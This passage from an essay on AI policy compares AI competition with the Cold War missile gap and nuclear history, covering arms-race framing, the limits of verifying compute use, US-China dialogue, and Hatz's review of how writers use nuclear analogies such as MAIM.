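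Unlike ICBMs, AI is also useful in almost every part of civilian life. A country that built too many missiles wasted money, while one that built too few weakened only its defense. A government that held back AI because it doubted the Chinese threat would also delay new medicines and cheaper services. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, although they accept it for some military uses.

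Feedback is much faster in AI. Analysts needed about four years and a new kind of satellite to correct the missile gap estimates. When a company releases a model, thousands of people test it within days, and exaggerated claims about it rarely last long. This testing makes a mistake as large as the missile gap unlikely for released models, but it does much less to prevent mistakes about secret projects or leaders' intentions.

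On those questions, AI may be harder to observe than missiles were. A satellite photograph of a launch site showed roughly what the site was for, but a photograph of a data center shows only its size and perhaps its power supply. An earlier chapter of the Perry World House volume explains that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but can hardly tell whether that power is running a shopping service or training a military model. A country can also rent computers abroad or use better methods to get more out of the same chips. Inspectors might one day require companies to account for how they used their chips, which would leave less of that use unexplained, but the technology for this is not ready.

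Governments could still learn something by talking. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In 1960 American analysts had no such channel for asking about Soviet missiles, though they would have had little reason to believe the answers.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because writers use it in ways that require little similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to help them say exactly how AI is different, and they take warnings from failed policies. They also cite bold proposals from the 1940s, such as international control of all dangerous atomic work, to make ambitious ideas about AI easier to discuss. The differences can be instructive too. Researchers who asked whether AI needs an equivalent of the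 International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, mostly concluded that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium, and some then turned to tracking chips.

This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but weaker evidence that doing so leads to good policy. Hatz included only works that already use nuclear history to give advice about AI, so writers who found the comparison unhelpful were unlikely to appear. She cites MAIM as an example of the first of the three uses, but none of them guarantees that the resulting idea is sound.

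Her distinction helps sort the arguments in this section by how much similarity each needs. Belfield's question needs very little, since people can misjudge a rival in any competition where secrecy is common and the stakes seem high. Rideout needs somewhat more, because AI companies have to be able to protect what matters most, as the Air Force could protect its missiles. MAIM needs the most, because governments would have to see a rival's AI project clearly enough to know when to attack it, and they could not see even a rival's missiles that clearly.
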